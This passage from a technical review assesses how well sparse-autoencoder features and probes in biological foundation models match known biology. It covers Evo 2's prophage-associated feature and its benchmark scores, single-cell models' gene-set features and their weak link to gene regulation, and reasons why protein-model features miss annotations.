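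The way Nucleotide Transformer splits its input makes stable motif features less likely. It processes DNA in chunks of six bases, so it divides the same ten-base motif in six different ways depending on where the motif starts. The model would have to learn that these six sets of chunks are equivalent before a single feature could represent the motif.

*Decode-gLM* also found a feature that fired on an enhancer from cytomegalovirus, a regulatory sequence that laboratories often build into engineered DNA to switch genes on strongly. The training data were supposed to contain no viral genomes, but the study traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases, where viral sequence had ended up in other organisms' records. The feature's match to the enhancer was correct, but it does not show that the model had learned viral regulation in general.

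### RNA models

Researchers have done less work on models trained only on RNA. *SAE-RNA* (2025) applied an SAE to RiNALMo, an RNA language model, and compared the SAE's features with known kinds of RNA, mainly families of non-coding RNA, which functions without encoding a protein. Like members of a protein family, members of an RNA family have similar sequences, so features should match these families easily, and a match would show little about which part of the molecule the feature responds to.

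Many non-coding RNAs have a shape in common, which forms when bases far apart in the chain pair up. During evolution, one base of a pair can change if its partner changes too, so the sequence varies while the pairing remains. As with disulfide bonds in proteins, an ordinary SAE feature can fire on both bases but can't encode that they are paired. Features of RNA models may therefore match RNA families well but base pairings poorly, even if the model has learned both.

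### Probes for known concepts

When researchers already know which concept they want, they can train a probe on Evo 2's activations instead of using an SAE. Brixi and colleagues trained an exon probe on about 75 eukaryotes and tested it on eight other species, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.99. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random exon base above a random base from elsewhere in a gene, so random guessing would score 0.5. Evo 2 itself had trained on at least some of the eight species, including humans, but these results are still much broader evidence of generalisation than one gene from a mammoth.

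The probe had another advantage over the SAE's exon features. The researchers ran Evo 2 once along each strand and gave the probe both activations for every base, so it had context from both sides. It could therefore use the GT at the start of an intron, whereas f/25666 has to activate before Evo 2 reads that GT.

Probes also help to identify harmful mutations. Brixi and colleagues trained a small neural network on Evo 2's activations for nearly 3,900 single-letter changes in BRCA1, a gene in which harmful mutations raise the risk of breast cancer. Laboratory experiments had already shown which changes stop the gene from working. On changes held out from training, the network ranked a harmful one above a harmless one 95% of the time. All the changes were in the same gene, so we can't assume the network would do as well on other genes.

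Goodfire has built lightweight classifiers on Evo 2's activations that predict a variant's effect and explain it by the biological features the variant disrupts. For instance, if a mutation greatly lowers the output of a splice-site probe but barely changes the outputs of other probes, faulty splicing is a likely explanation. Unlike a prediction of harm alone, this explanation gives a doctor or geneticist something specific to check, such as whether the patient's RNA is missing an exon.

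Other data can sometimes be more useful than the model's activations, however. Kalra and colleagues also tried to filter out false structural variants by rejecting calls that activated certain SAE features. This gave an F1 of 91.1%, lower than the 93.8% from accepting every call. A standard classifier using 15 hand-chosen measurements reached 95.7%. Its most useful input was the number of sequencing reads supporting a variant, which Evo 2 never receives.

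## One feature tested closely: Evo 2 and integrated viruses

Feature f/19746 of the Evo 2 SAE is unusual because a second research group has tested it on genomes that its discoverers did not choose. Brixi and colleagues linked it to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial ones. About a year later, in *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran it on 80 bacterial genomes in which experts had located the prophages. The feature overlaps with prophages well enough to count as a match under most definitions, but what it represents is still unclear.

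### Prophages and CRISPR spacers

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Some phages kill the cell at once. Others insert their DNA into the bacterium's chromosome, where it becomes a prophage, typically tens of thousands of bases long. The cell copies the prophage along with its own genes each time it divides. A prophage may later cut itself out and make new viruses, but mutations often disable it first, leaving what biologists call a cryptic prophage. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, has about nine of these, which together make up less than 4% of its genome.

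It's often hard to say where a prophage begins and ends, or whether a stretch of DNA is one at all. Phages swap segments with each other and sometimes pick up bacterial genes. Bacteria also carry other mobile DNA, such as integrative and conjugative elements (ICEs). These insert themselves into the chromosome much as prophages do, often with similar enzymes, but they pass directly from cell to cell without forming a virus. "Genomic island" is a looser term for any block of genes a bacterium acquired from elsewhere.

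Many bacteria also store short pieces of phage DNA as a defence. A cell that survives an infection can copy about 30 bases of the phage's DNA into a part of its own genome called a CRISPR array, where a repeated sequence alternates with different stored pieces, called spacers. The cell makes RNA copies of the spacers and uses them to recognise and cut matching DNA if the phage returns. A spacer usually comes from a virus, but it is only about a thousandth as long as a prophage and contains no complete genes.

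### How the feature was found

Brixi and colleagues randomly chose 100 genomes of bacteria and archaea and located phage regions in them with geNomad, a program that combines a search for known viral genes with a neural network. They ran a contrastive feature search on stretches of 100,000 bases, each with a phage region in the middle and bacterial DNA on both sides. Feature f/19746 had the largest difference in mean strength. The researchers also compared its mean strength in phage regions with its mean strength in bacterial stretches of the same length from the same genome.

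Matching the length and the genome makes this a fair comparison, but it has weaknesses. The researchers apparently used the same 100 genomes to choose the feature and to evaluate it, and the labels were another program's predictions. Prophages are also rare, so even weak firing across the rest of the genome can add up to many false alarms, which a difference in means can hide.

In *E. coli* K-12, the feature fired on the prophages listed in RefSeq, including a cryptic one called CPZ-55. Before plotting the whole genome, Brixi and colleagues removed every activation that had no active neighbour. This is a reasonable way to make a plot readable, but the published plot therefore shows less scattered firing than the SAE produced.

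Evo 2's training data made it likely to learn something about phages. Phage genomes made up about 3% of the early data, and in later training each of these genomes began with a tag giving its taxonomic classification. Training didn't require the model to predict the tags, but the model could use them to predict the DNA that followed. The tags therefore distinguished phage genomes from bacterial ones, although no tag marked the prophages within a bacterial chromosome.

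### Editing a CRISPR array

The feature also fires on the spacers of a CRISPR array in *E. coli*, which seems to support the idea that it represents viral origin, since spacers and prophages have little else in common. But it also fires just after the array's last repeat, where there is no spacer. Evo 2 processes DNA from left to right, so its input at that point ends in another repeat and probably doesn't show that the array has ended.

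To find out what the feature was responding to, Brixi and colleagues edited the array in three ways.

| Edit | Response of f/19746 |
|---|---|
| Scramble each spacer and keep the repeats | Same pattern as in the natural array |
| Replace all the repeats with one scrambled sequence and keep the spacers | No response on the first two spacers |
| Replace each repeat with a different scrambled sequence and keep the spacers | The pattern disappears |

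The feature fired as before on a scrambled spacer, even though scrambling destroys the spacer's resemblance to any phage. It did not fire on the natural spacers when the repeats no longer matched each other, although the spacers' viral DNA was intact. In this array, the feature depends on the repeats around a spacer rather than on the spacer's own sequence.

The second edit used an invented repeat unrelated to CRISPR, which removed the response only on the first two spacers. Evo 2 probably treats a new sequence as a repeat only after it recurs, and the feature then fires after each copy. If so, the feature responds to the alternation of repeated and unrepeated DNA and doesn't need a familiar CRISPR repeat.

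Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and has not simply memorised phage sequences. The experiments rule out memorised spacers as the cause of the firing in this array, but they support an association with phages only if f/19746 already represents phages. Someone who first found the feature in CRISPR arrays would probably have called it "new sequence after a repeat" and been puzzled to see it fire on prophages. The experiments also cover only one array in one genome, so other arrays might give different results.

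### Three possible meanings

The feature could represent DNA of viral origin, the position after a repeat, or mobile and unusual DNA in general. The table shows how well each interpretation explains the observations.

| Observation | Viral origin | Position after a repeat | Mobile or unusual DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on prophages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fires on natural spacers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
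| Fires on scrambled spacers | Only if the repeat makes the model expect viral DNA | Yes | Yes |
| Fires after the last repeat | Only if the repeat makes the model expect viral DNA | Yes | Only if the repeat makes the model expect foreign DNA |
| Does not respond to natural spacers when the repeats all differ | Only if 30 bases are too few to recognise | Yes | Poorly |
| Fires on some unannotated regions with integrase and invertase genes | If these are overlooked prophages | No | Yes |

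The three unannotated regions are where the feature fired most strongly outside geNomad's phage regions in the 100 genomes. Brixi and colleagues found genes there that often occur in prophages, such as those for integrases and invertases. An integrase inserts mobile DNA into a chromosome, and ICEs have integrases too. An invertase flips a stretch of DNA. Some phages use one to switch between two versions of the fibres that attach them to bacteria, and some bacteria use similar enzymes to change their own surface proteins. These genes are consistent with prophages that geNomad missed, but also with other mobile DNA. Because the three regions were chosen for how strongly the feature fired, they are also weak evidence about its typical false alarm.

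The feature can't simply be responding to repeats, because it also fires on prophages. It probably isn't simply responding to unusual DNA either, because the third edit removed the response even though it left the array full of random sequence and unrelated spacers. Perhaps the feature fires when a specific sign, such as a CRISPR repeat or an integrase gene, indicates that acquired DNA is coming next. After either sign, the rest of the bacterial genome would be a poor guide to the next bases. This explanation fits the observations better than any of the simpler ones, but it is a guess made after seeing the results.

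### The test on 80 genomes

Because the SAE is public, Lindsey and colleagues could run the same feature on their own data. Their benchmark tests how well DNA models distinguish phage DNA from bacterial DNA. Its hardest part uses 80 genomes they collected from 47 species, containing 386 prophages that experts had located in earlier studies. These labels are better evidence than geNomad's predictions, which Brixi and colleagues had used to choose the feature.

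The results varied a great deal between genomes. In some, f/19746 fired cleanly on the prophages. In others it fired at a noisy background level throughout, or only in a few places that had nothing to do with prophages. After the researchers smoothed the signal, its average score was 0.636 on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which they used for all the methods they compared:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

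Here $TN$ is the number of true negatives, the pieces of DNA outside prophages that the method leaves unmarked. The MCC is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and −1 for complete disagreement. Unlike F1, it is never high for a method that marks everything. A feature that fires on every base of a bacterial genome has a high F1 for genes, as we saw earlier, but its MCC counts as zero.

To see what a score of 0.636 means, imagine a genome divided into 1,000 pieces, 40 of them in prophages. A method marks 40 pieces and gets 26 right. It has 14 false positives, 14 false negatives and 946 true negatives, so its MCC is

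$$\frac{26 \times 946 - 14 \times 14}{40 \times 960} \approx 0.635.$$

About a third of the DNA the feature marks as prophage is not prophage, and the feature misses about a third of the prophage DNA. But its score of 0.636 is an average over 80 genomes, and few of them may fit this description. The feature would have the same average if it scored 0.8 on 60 genomes and about 0.14 on the other 20.

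| Method | Based on | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| geNomad | Known viral genes and a neural network | 0.794 |
| PHASTER | Similarity to known phages | 0.786 |
| PIDE | Activations of a protein language model | 0.715 |
| Evo 2 classifier | All of the model's activations | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini classifier | A DNA model with 110 million parameters | 0.658 |
| f/19746 | One feature of the Evo 2 SAE | 0.636 |
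| PhiSpy | An older, purpose-built program | 0.585 |
| VirSorter2 | A purpose-built program for finding viruses | 0.387 |

This is a good result for a single feature. The SAE learned f/19746 without any labels, yet the feature scored only 0.044 lower than the Evo 2 classifier, which Lindsey and colleagues trained on thousands of labelled pieces of phage and bacterial DNA. Brixi and colleagues hoped features like this one would improve genome annotation. So far there is little reason to use it in place of geNomad, which does considerably better and supplied the labels Brixi and colleagues used to find the feature.

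These scores depend heavily on how the signal was processed. Lindsey and colleagues measured how far each position's signal was above the average for its own genome, smoothed the result in both directions, joined nearby regions and discarded short ones. For the Evo 2 classifier, these steps raised the MCC from 0.439 to 0.680, mostly by removing false positives. They also tuned the settings for each model, apparently on the same 80 genomes, which would make the scores somewhat optimistic. If they didn't tune PhiSpy and VirSorter2 the same way, the feature's lead over those programs may partly reflect that tuning.

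Lindsey and colleagues added the adjustment for each genome because they noticed that the background level of prophage signal varied. The same activation strength of f/19746 can therefore be strong evidence for a prophage in one species and close to normal in another. Someone using the feature on a new genome would have to check its background level there before trusting any single activation.

### Why the feature works only in some genomes

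Lindsey and colleagues suggest two reasons for the uneven results. Evo 2's training data may have included too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, since much of the data came from eukaryotes. Alternatively, the model may spread its information about prophages over several features or layers, with f/19746 capturing only part of it.

Comparing the feature with the Evo 2 classifier genome by genome would help distinguish these explanations. If both fail on a genome, the model probably lacks the information. If only the feature fails, the information is in the activations but this feature doesn't capture it. The small difference between the average scores doesn't show which explanation is right, because the feature and the classifier may fail on different genomes.

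The feature might also represent something other than prophages. If it responds to acquired DNA in general, it will produce more false positives in genomes with many ICEs and genomic islands, and further training on bacteria would not make it specific to prophages.

### Untrained models and shuffled DNA

Some of the benchmark's other tests examine whether simple statistics are enough to distinguish phage DNA. Lindsey and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of seven families of DNA models, using equal numbers of phage and bacterial fragments. They repeated this with untrained copies of the models with random weights. These tests are relevant to the idea that a model might respond to unusual DNA in general, although they evaluate the classifiers rather than f/19746.

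On fragments of 8,000 bases, a linear classifier scored an MCC of 0.974 with the trained Evo 2 and 0.704 with the untrained copy. Most of that score is possible without training because the untrained copy's activations still reflect which letters and short combinations are common in the input, and these differ between phages and bacteria. The gain from training varied widely between models. The score rose from 0.260 to 0.910 for megaDNA, a model trained on phage genomes, but only from 0.723 to 0.835 for Caduceus, a small model trained on human DNA.

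With a three-layer classifier on fragments of 2,000 bases, the trained Evo 2 scored 0.944 and the untrained one 0.258. This much larger gap probably overstates the advantage of training Evo 2, because a linear classifier scored 0.618 on the same untrained activations. A three-layer network can represent anything a linear one can, so the three-layer classifier was probably trained badly, and the linear result is a fairer baseline.

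The researchers also shuffled the letters within each test fragment. This keeps the proportions of A, C, G and T but destroys their order, so a classifier that relied only on those proportions would still do well. The Evo 2 classifiers scored between 0.012 and 0.123, depending on the fragment length, and no model scored much above 0.13. The proportions of single letters therefore explain little of the classifiers' success. Shuffling also destroys codons and other short combinations of letters, so the test can't show whether the classifiers recognise viral genes or only the short combinations typical of phage DNA.

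Clean fragments are also an easier test than whole genomes. Lindsey and colleagues removed bacterial genomes with clear similarity to known phages before choosing the bacterial fragments. The Evo 2 classifier had a false positive rate of 4.4% on bacterial fragments of 2,000 bases and 12.5% on whole genomes before smoothing. They attribute the increase to mobile elements, genomic islands and decayed prophages, which share many properties with intact prophages.

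### The 305 unannotated regions

Some apparent false positives could be real prophages that the experts missed. To check, Lindsey and colleagues pooled the predictions of 17 models and kept 305 regions that at least two models marked but that overlapped no annotated prophage. They examined the genes in each region by hand.

| Classification | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
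| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Genomic island or ICE | 31 |
| Genomic island | 16 |
| Unlikely phage | 31 |

These candidates show that the reference labels are incomplete. If only the 22 likely phages are real, the experts missed about 5% of the prophages (22 of 408). If the 92 possible ones are real too, the experts missed 23% (114 of 500). Some of the feature's false positives may therefore be real prophages, but we can't say how many without checking where it fired. The candidates came from classifiers on several models, not from f/19746, so they don't show that the feature can find new prophages.

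One strong candidate was a region of about 44,000 bases in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*. Fourteen models marked it, and it contained 24 genes for building virus particles or bursting the host cell. But agreement between models was not a reliable sign of a prophage. Of the candidates that at least ten models marked, nine were likely phages and ten had only a weak phage signal. Models trained on the same phage and bacterial fragments may well make the same mistakes.

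Lindsey and colleagues argue that most of the candidates are genuine mobile DNA that resembles prophages. That conclusion depends on how one counts the 113 regions with a weak signal, which had only one or two genes for parts of a virus particle. These regions may be decayed prophages, as the researchers think, but the evidence for any one of them is weak. Only 47 regions were clearly classified as genomic islands or ICEs.

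### What kind of match this is

f/19746 probably matches "prophage" by the usual standard. Other DNA models with similar MCCs in the benchmark had F1 scores of about 0.6, so this feature would likely pass a threshold of 0.5. But that score would describe smoothed regions, adjusted for each genome's background, not the bases where the feature fires. The match is therefore looser than those in protein models, where researchers compare a feature's strength directly with the annotation.

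The match also shows where the feature fires more clearly than it shows what the feature means. The label "prophage" is a useful guide to where it will fire in *E. coli* and some other genomes, but no one would have expected from that label that it also fires on scrambled spacers. In their methods, Brixi and colleagues call it a "prophage-associated feature", which describes it better than "prophage detector" or "phage concept".

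Experiments with the public SAE could help show whether the feature represents viral origin or inserted DNA. Some phages, such as T4, never insert themselves into a chromosome. The feature should fire throughout their genomes if it represents viral origin, but stay mostly inactive if it represents inserted DNA. ICEs without viral genes should give the reverse result. Inside ordinary prophages, strong firing on the genes for the virus's head and tail would favour viral origin, while firing mainly around the integrase would favour mobile DNA in general.

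## Single-cell models: gene sets and gene regulation

Geneformer and scGPT read a cell as a list of its active genes. Their features therefore fire on genes, and researchers compare those features with gene sets. Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of both models and found that about half of Geneformer's features and a third of scGPT's correspond to known gene sets. He found almost no sign that Geneformer's features reflect which genes control which.

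### How the models represent a cell

Geneformer receives each cell as a ranked list of genes. Software divides each gene's count by its typical level across the training data and lists the genes from the highest ratio to the lowest. For example, if a cell has 300 RNA copies of a ribosomal gene whose typical level is 400, and 6 copies of a transcription factor gene whose typical level is 2, the ratios are 0.75 and 3. The transcription factor gene ranks higher, although the cell contains fifty times as much RNA from the ribosomal gene. Ranking genes this way emphasizes what is distinctive about a cell. The review *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* (2026) notes that it also plays down absolute amounts and genes with no RNA. scGPT keeps more of this information because it receives each gene's identity and a number for its expression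 level.

Each layer computes one activation per gene per cell, so an SAE feature has a strength for every gene in every cell. For example, one feature in Geneformer's first layer fires most strongly on CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, which cells use when they divide. Kendiukhov's enrichment tests used lists of each feature's top 20 genes, which don't record the cells where the feature fired. If one feature fired on these genes only in immune cells and another only in kidney cells, they would have the same list and match the same gene sets.

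### The atlas

For Geneformer, Kendiukhov used 2,000 cells from the leukaemia cell line K562. Each cell had about 2,000 active genes, which gave roughly 4 million activations per layer. He trained each layer's SAE on a million of them. TopK kept 32 features at each position. He counted a feature as live if it fired at least once across 100,000 held-out positions.

| | Geneformer V2-316M | scGPT |
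|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Cells | 2,000 K562 cells | 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Live features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Enriched for at least one term | 43,241 (52.4%) | 7,595 (31.0%) |
| Lowest and highest layer | 45.4% and 58.6% | 28.7% and 33.9% |
| Variance the SAE explains (mean) | 81.7% | 90.2% |

Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT has fewer annotated features because its numerical input spreads information more evenly over them. But the two sets of SAEs were trained on different cells and had different dictionary sizes, so the difference may have little to do with the models. Running both models on the same cells would be a fairer comparison.

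Of the five databases, the Gene Ontology and Reactome, a database of biological pathways, supplied 89% of Geneformer's matching pairs of a feature and a term. KEGG, another pathway database, supplied about 10%, and TRRUST, which lists the known targets of transcription factors, supplied only 2,222 pairs, or 0.7%. The 52.4% is therefore almost entirely a measure of agreement with catalogues of biological processes. TRRUST's small share doesn't show that the features ignore regulation, because TRRUST is a much smaller database.

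In Geneformer, the share of annotated features falls from 58.6% in layer 0 to 45.4% in layer 8, recovers to 56.2% in layer 11 and ends at 47.0% in layer 17. Early features tend to match molecular machinery such as DNA replication, while those around layer 11 match broader processes such as cell differentiation. Kendiukhov interprets the dip in the middle layers as a stage of more abstract computation that no single database term describes. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from Geneformer, since the annotated share in scGPT barely changes across layers.

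He also writes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70. But that total combines 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Within one layer the ratio is four, which he set by choosing the dictionary size. The same process can also be counted more than once, since layers 0 and 11 both have features for cell division.

His other evidence for superposition is that 99.8% of the features don't line up with any of the 50 main directions of variation in their layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when thousands of features point in different directions, only a small fraction of them can line up with one of those 50.

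### Why 52.4% is not comparable with a protein match rate

As explained earlier, an enrichment test accepts much weaker agreement than an F1 threshold does. With large gene sets, even a perfect list of 20 genes would fail the F1 test. Suppose all 20 genes belong to a set of 100. Recall is only 0.2 and F1 is 0.33, below the usual threshold of 0.5. For a set of $K$ genes, where $K$ is at least 20, the best possible score is

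$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 20}{20 + K},$$

so a list of 20 genes can never exceed 0.5 against a set of 60 or more.

Protein studies score residues against annotated sites and domains, while Kendiukhov scored genes, averaged over cells, against thousands of overlapping terms. Unlike Simon and Zou, he doesn't report a retest on held-out data. He also doesn't report a comparison with an untrained dictionary.

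A percentage like this is easier to interpret next to a baseline from the same test. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* trained an SAE on AIDO.Cell, another single-cell model, using a small dataset of blood cells. About 64% of the SAE's features had a significant Gene Ontology term, compared with about 34% of the units in the raw activations.

### Genes that occur together and genes that control each other

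One of Geneformer's annotated features activates most strongly on RRM1, E2F1, MCM4, MCM6 and RAD51. Cells use these genes to copy and repair DNA, so the feature matches DNA replication well. E2F1 is also a transcription factor that switches on several of the others, but the list doesn't distinguish it from the genes it controls. The list could look the same if MCM4 controlled E2F1, or if a sixth gene controlled all five.

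Matching a catalogue of genes that occur together is different from matching a causal relation between genes, because regulation has a direction and co-occurrence does not. If cells with a lot of E2F1 RNA tend to have a lot of MCM4 RNA, the reverse is also true. But reducing E2F1 should lower MCM4, while reducing MCM4 need not lower E2F1.

Training does little to make the models distinguish gene regulation from co-expression. When a gene is hidden, the genes that regulate it, the genes it regulates and other genes under the same control can all help to predict it. Even a feature that matches TRRUST may not represent regulation, because the expression of a transcription factor's targets often rises and falls together, and the feature could group them for that reason alone.

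### Testing features against gene knockdowns

To test whether one gene affects others, researchers have to change that gene and see what happens to the rest. In CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), they direct a form of the protein Cas9 that can't cut DNA to the start of a gene, where it blocks the cell from copying the gene into RNA. Single-cell sequencing then shows which other genes became more or less active.

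Kendiukhov took 100 genes from a large CRISPRi dataset on K562 cells, including 48 transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST. For each gene, he ran 20 cells with the knockdown through Geneformer, encoded the activations with the layer 11 SAE, and looked for features that were clearly stronger or weaker than in untreated cells. For the transcription factors, he then tested whether the top genes of the responding features included more of the factor's known targets than expected by chance.

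Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) changed features specific to their known targets when knocked down, far below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as his criterion for success. He concludes that the features respond to a general shift in the cell's state, and that the models contain organised knowledge of which genes work together but minimal regulatory logic. He ran this test only on Geneformer, so it provides no direct evidence about scGPT.

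Three successes may be no better than chance. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by accident, we would expect 2.4 of the 48 to pass.

The test was easy in one respect, because Geneformer received cells in which the targets had already changed. A feature that grouped genes by their regulator could have responded simply because those genes had moved in the ranking. The failure therefore suggests that the features group genes by process and not by regulator. The test doesn't show whether Geneformer could predict the effects of a knockdown from an untreated cell.

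The test was demanding in another way, because on average only about 2.5 of the layer's roughly 4,600 features responded to a knockdown, which left few chances to find a specific one. Using more than 20 cells per gene might have made weaker responses detectable.

### One cell type, one SAE and an incomplete reference

K562 cells use only some of the body's regulatory programmes, so an SAE trained on them might lack features for the rest. Kendiukhov trained new SAEs at four layers on an equal mixture of data from K562 cells and from immune, kidney and lung cells. The best layer, again layer 11, had specific responses for 5 of the 48 factors (10.4%). None of the five was among the original three, as one would expect if most of these results were accidental.

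Kendiukhov overstates this result in taking it as confirmation that the limitation lies in Geneformer and not in the SAE's training data. The knockdowns made the training data more varied, but the cells were still K562 cells, so the experiment didn't test regulation in any other cell type.

The choice of SAE is a separate problem. Kendiukhov acknowledges that he tried only one ratio of features to dimensions and one sparsity level. The layer 11 SAE also left about 18% of the variance unexplained, and that remainder could contain some regulatory information.

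Evidence that doesn't involve SAEs makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), Kendiukhov used Geneformer's attention weights to predict which genes would change after each knockdown. The weights ranked a gene that changed above one that didn't about 70% of the time, the same as simple correlations between genes. Ranking genes by how much they vary between cells was right 88% of the time, even though that ranking is identical for every knockdown. Adding the attention weights to such simple measurements didn't improve the predictions. In RPE1, a line of retinal cells, attention did better than correlation but still worse than gene variability.

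Features may also fail to match TRRUST because it contains only a fraction of real regulatory relations. A feature could respond to true targets that nobody has recorded. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, switched off one feature at a time, recorded which later features changed, and turned these links into pairs of genes. The pairs appeared in TRRUST only 1.12 times as often as expected by chance, but 2.06 times as often in a reference based on ChIP-seq, a laboratory method that finds where transcription factors bind to DNA.

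This supports the objection to TRRUST, but the second reference is very lenient, since it links 37.5% of all possible transcription factor and gene pairs. Its background also includes genes that are silent in K562 cells, which transcription factors bind less often. The pairs from Geneformer come from active genes, so they would probably score above chance even if the model had no information about which factor controls which gene.

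Kendiukhov also checked whether effects in the model and in real cells went in the same direction. If switching off a feature for gene A weakens a feature for gene B, then knocking down A in a cell should lower B's expression. Because most effects in both the model and the cells were decreases, the two would agree by chance in 52.06% of K562 pairs, and they actually agreed in 52.08%. In RPE1 cells, the expected agreement was 56.05% and the actual agreement was 56.40%.

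For pairs that ChIP-seq supports, agreement exceeded the expected value by 0.89 percentage points in K562 and 1.03 points in RPE1. Kendiukhov describes this as a weak but detectable sign of direct regulation. However, the standard errors for these 3,545 and 5,009 pairs are about 0.8 and 0.7 points even if all the pairs are independent, so the signal may not be real.

### Independent studies

Other groups have found similar links between features and known biology. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, trained SAEs on scGPT and on scVI, a smaller model of a different design. They used one activation vector per cell, so each feature activates for a whole cell. To find which genes drive a feature, they replaced one gene's expression at a time with its value in a similar cell where the feature was inactive,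 and measured how much the feature's activation fell. This is better evidence than a list of strongly activated genes because it shows which genes the feature depends on.

An immunologist then examined random samples of 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which, and found the features easier to interpret. Still, nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or an enrichment test. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, which covers scGPT, Geneformer and a third model, found features for technical signals as well as biological ones. Some features may therefore reflect how a laboratory processed its samples.

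The negative result on regulation has less independent support, because the main tests all come from Kendiukhov. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, reach a more favourable conclusion about another model, Cell2Sentence. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates what part of a network computes, and report that the circuits they extracted correspond to real biological mechanisms. This finding doesn't contradict Kendiukhov's result, because a circuit can resemble a known pathway when the pathway's genes occur together.

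A better test would use a fully known regulatory network. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) does this with synthetic data, examining which genes an scGPT-based model's predictions depend on after training on perturbations. Kendiukhov argues that models would need perturbation data during pretraining to learn causal relations, because training on undisturbed cells does little to encourage this.

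## Why a feature may match no annotation

Roughly four out of five features in the small ESM-2 match no Swiss-Prot annotation, and there are at least seven possible reasons. The database may lack the label, or the feature may be finer or coarser than the label. The model may spread the concept over several directions, so that no single feature captures it. The feature may be an artefact of the SAE. It may track a sequence's composition, its species or a bias in the data. It may be useful only for the model's predictions, or it may mark biology that nobody has described. Several of these reasons can apply to the same feature, and each needs a different test.

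### Missing labels

A label is missing when a feature marks something biologists know about, but the database has no entry for it at that place. For example, Swiss-Prot had no entry for the Nudix box that InterPro recorded. Researchers can test for a missing label by checking other databases or by comparing the feature with a property that no curator has to enter, such as the protein's shape.

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) trained a classifier for each SAE feature of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 to predict where in a protein the feature fires. The classifier's inputs were 44 numbers describing the 21 residues around each position. These numbers cover how the chain bends and twists, how many other residues lie nearby and roughly which amino acids are present. The shapes came from AlphaFold's predicted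 structures.

In layer 4, InterPro labels predicted feature firing better than chance for 61% of features, and local shape did so for 93%. At least 31% of features were therefore linked to shape but to no InterPro label. Most of the links to shape are weak. Setlur and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages a classifier's precision over all thresholds and is about 0.01 here for random guessing. Of the features linked to shape, 82% scored below 0.3 and only 6% scored above 0.6. Local shape explains a few features well and the rest partially at best. The check also isn't fully independent, because AlphaFold's predictions rely on the same kind of coupled mutations that ESM-2 learns from.

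### Finer and coarser features

A feature can also detect a real category that is broader or narrower than any label in the database. The usual F1 threshold of 0.5 allows some difference in breadth, so a feature can still match a concept if it covers almost three times as many instances as the concept, or only slightly more than a third of the concept's instances.

Whether a feature matches an annotation depends on dictionary size, as Biohub's metal-binding example shows. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for all metal-binding sites, and zinc fingers make up a fifth of these sites. Against the label "zinc finger", the feature has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33, so it doesn't match. Against a label for all metal-binding sites, its F1 would be 1.

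A larger dictionary may instead have a separate feature for each kind of site, which researchers call feature splitting. The limit on active features encourages this. A general metal feature adds the same vector at every metal site, so the SAE needs further features to represent how zinc sites differ from calcium sites. A dedicated zinc-finger feature can represent both what metal sites share and what is specific to zinc fingers, which leaves more of the allowed active features for everything else about the residue.

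Splitting can continue until the features are narrower than the labels. If an even larger dictionary has four zinc-finger features that each detect a different quarter of all zinc fingers, each feature has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. None of them counts as a match, although together they cover the concept exactly. When features instead split a domain by position, each can match the domain's label, as with the kinase features. A larger dictionary can therefore raise or lower the match rate without any change in the protein model.

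Setlur and colleagues found four features in layer 4 that split a domain by position. All four had the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each fired on a different part of the domain. When two of them fired on the same protein, they had no residues in common 81% of the time.

Splitting can also leave gaps in the general feature, which is known as absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from language models, where a feature for words that start with L may not fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. In a protein model, a metal-binding feature might stop firing on zinc fingers once they had their own feature. It would then mean "metal-binding site, except zinc fingers", and no database has that category.

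Some dictionary entries combine several narrower concepts. Goodfire's *ESM-C layer 60 manifolds* plots the residues to which each of 24 dictionary entries responds most strongly. Each plot has a dense middle and a few arms, and the arms often have different annotations. For entry 8177, 30.1% of the annotated residues in one arm belonged to the DUF1214 family, compared with 0.7% in the other arms. The difference was 44-fold on the proteins used to define the arms and 16-fold on held-out proteins. DUF stands for "domain of unknown function", so even a good match with this label would give little information about what the protein does.

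To test for a mismatch in breadth, researchers can score the feature against higher levels of a hierarchy, such as the enzyme codes that Silberg and colleagues used, or score several similar features as a group. The four zinc-finger features would each fail alone but reach an F1 of 1 together. Trying many groups creates many more chances for an accidental match, so the best-scoring group needs to be retested on new proteins. Researchers could also use Biohub's SAEs of five sizes for the same layer of ESMC to follow how a category splits as SAE size increases.

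### Concepts that need several directions

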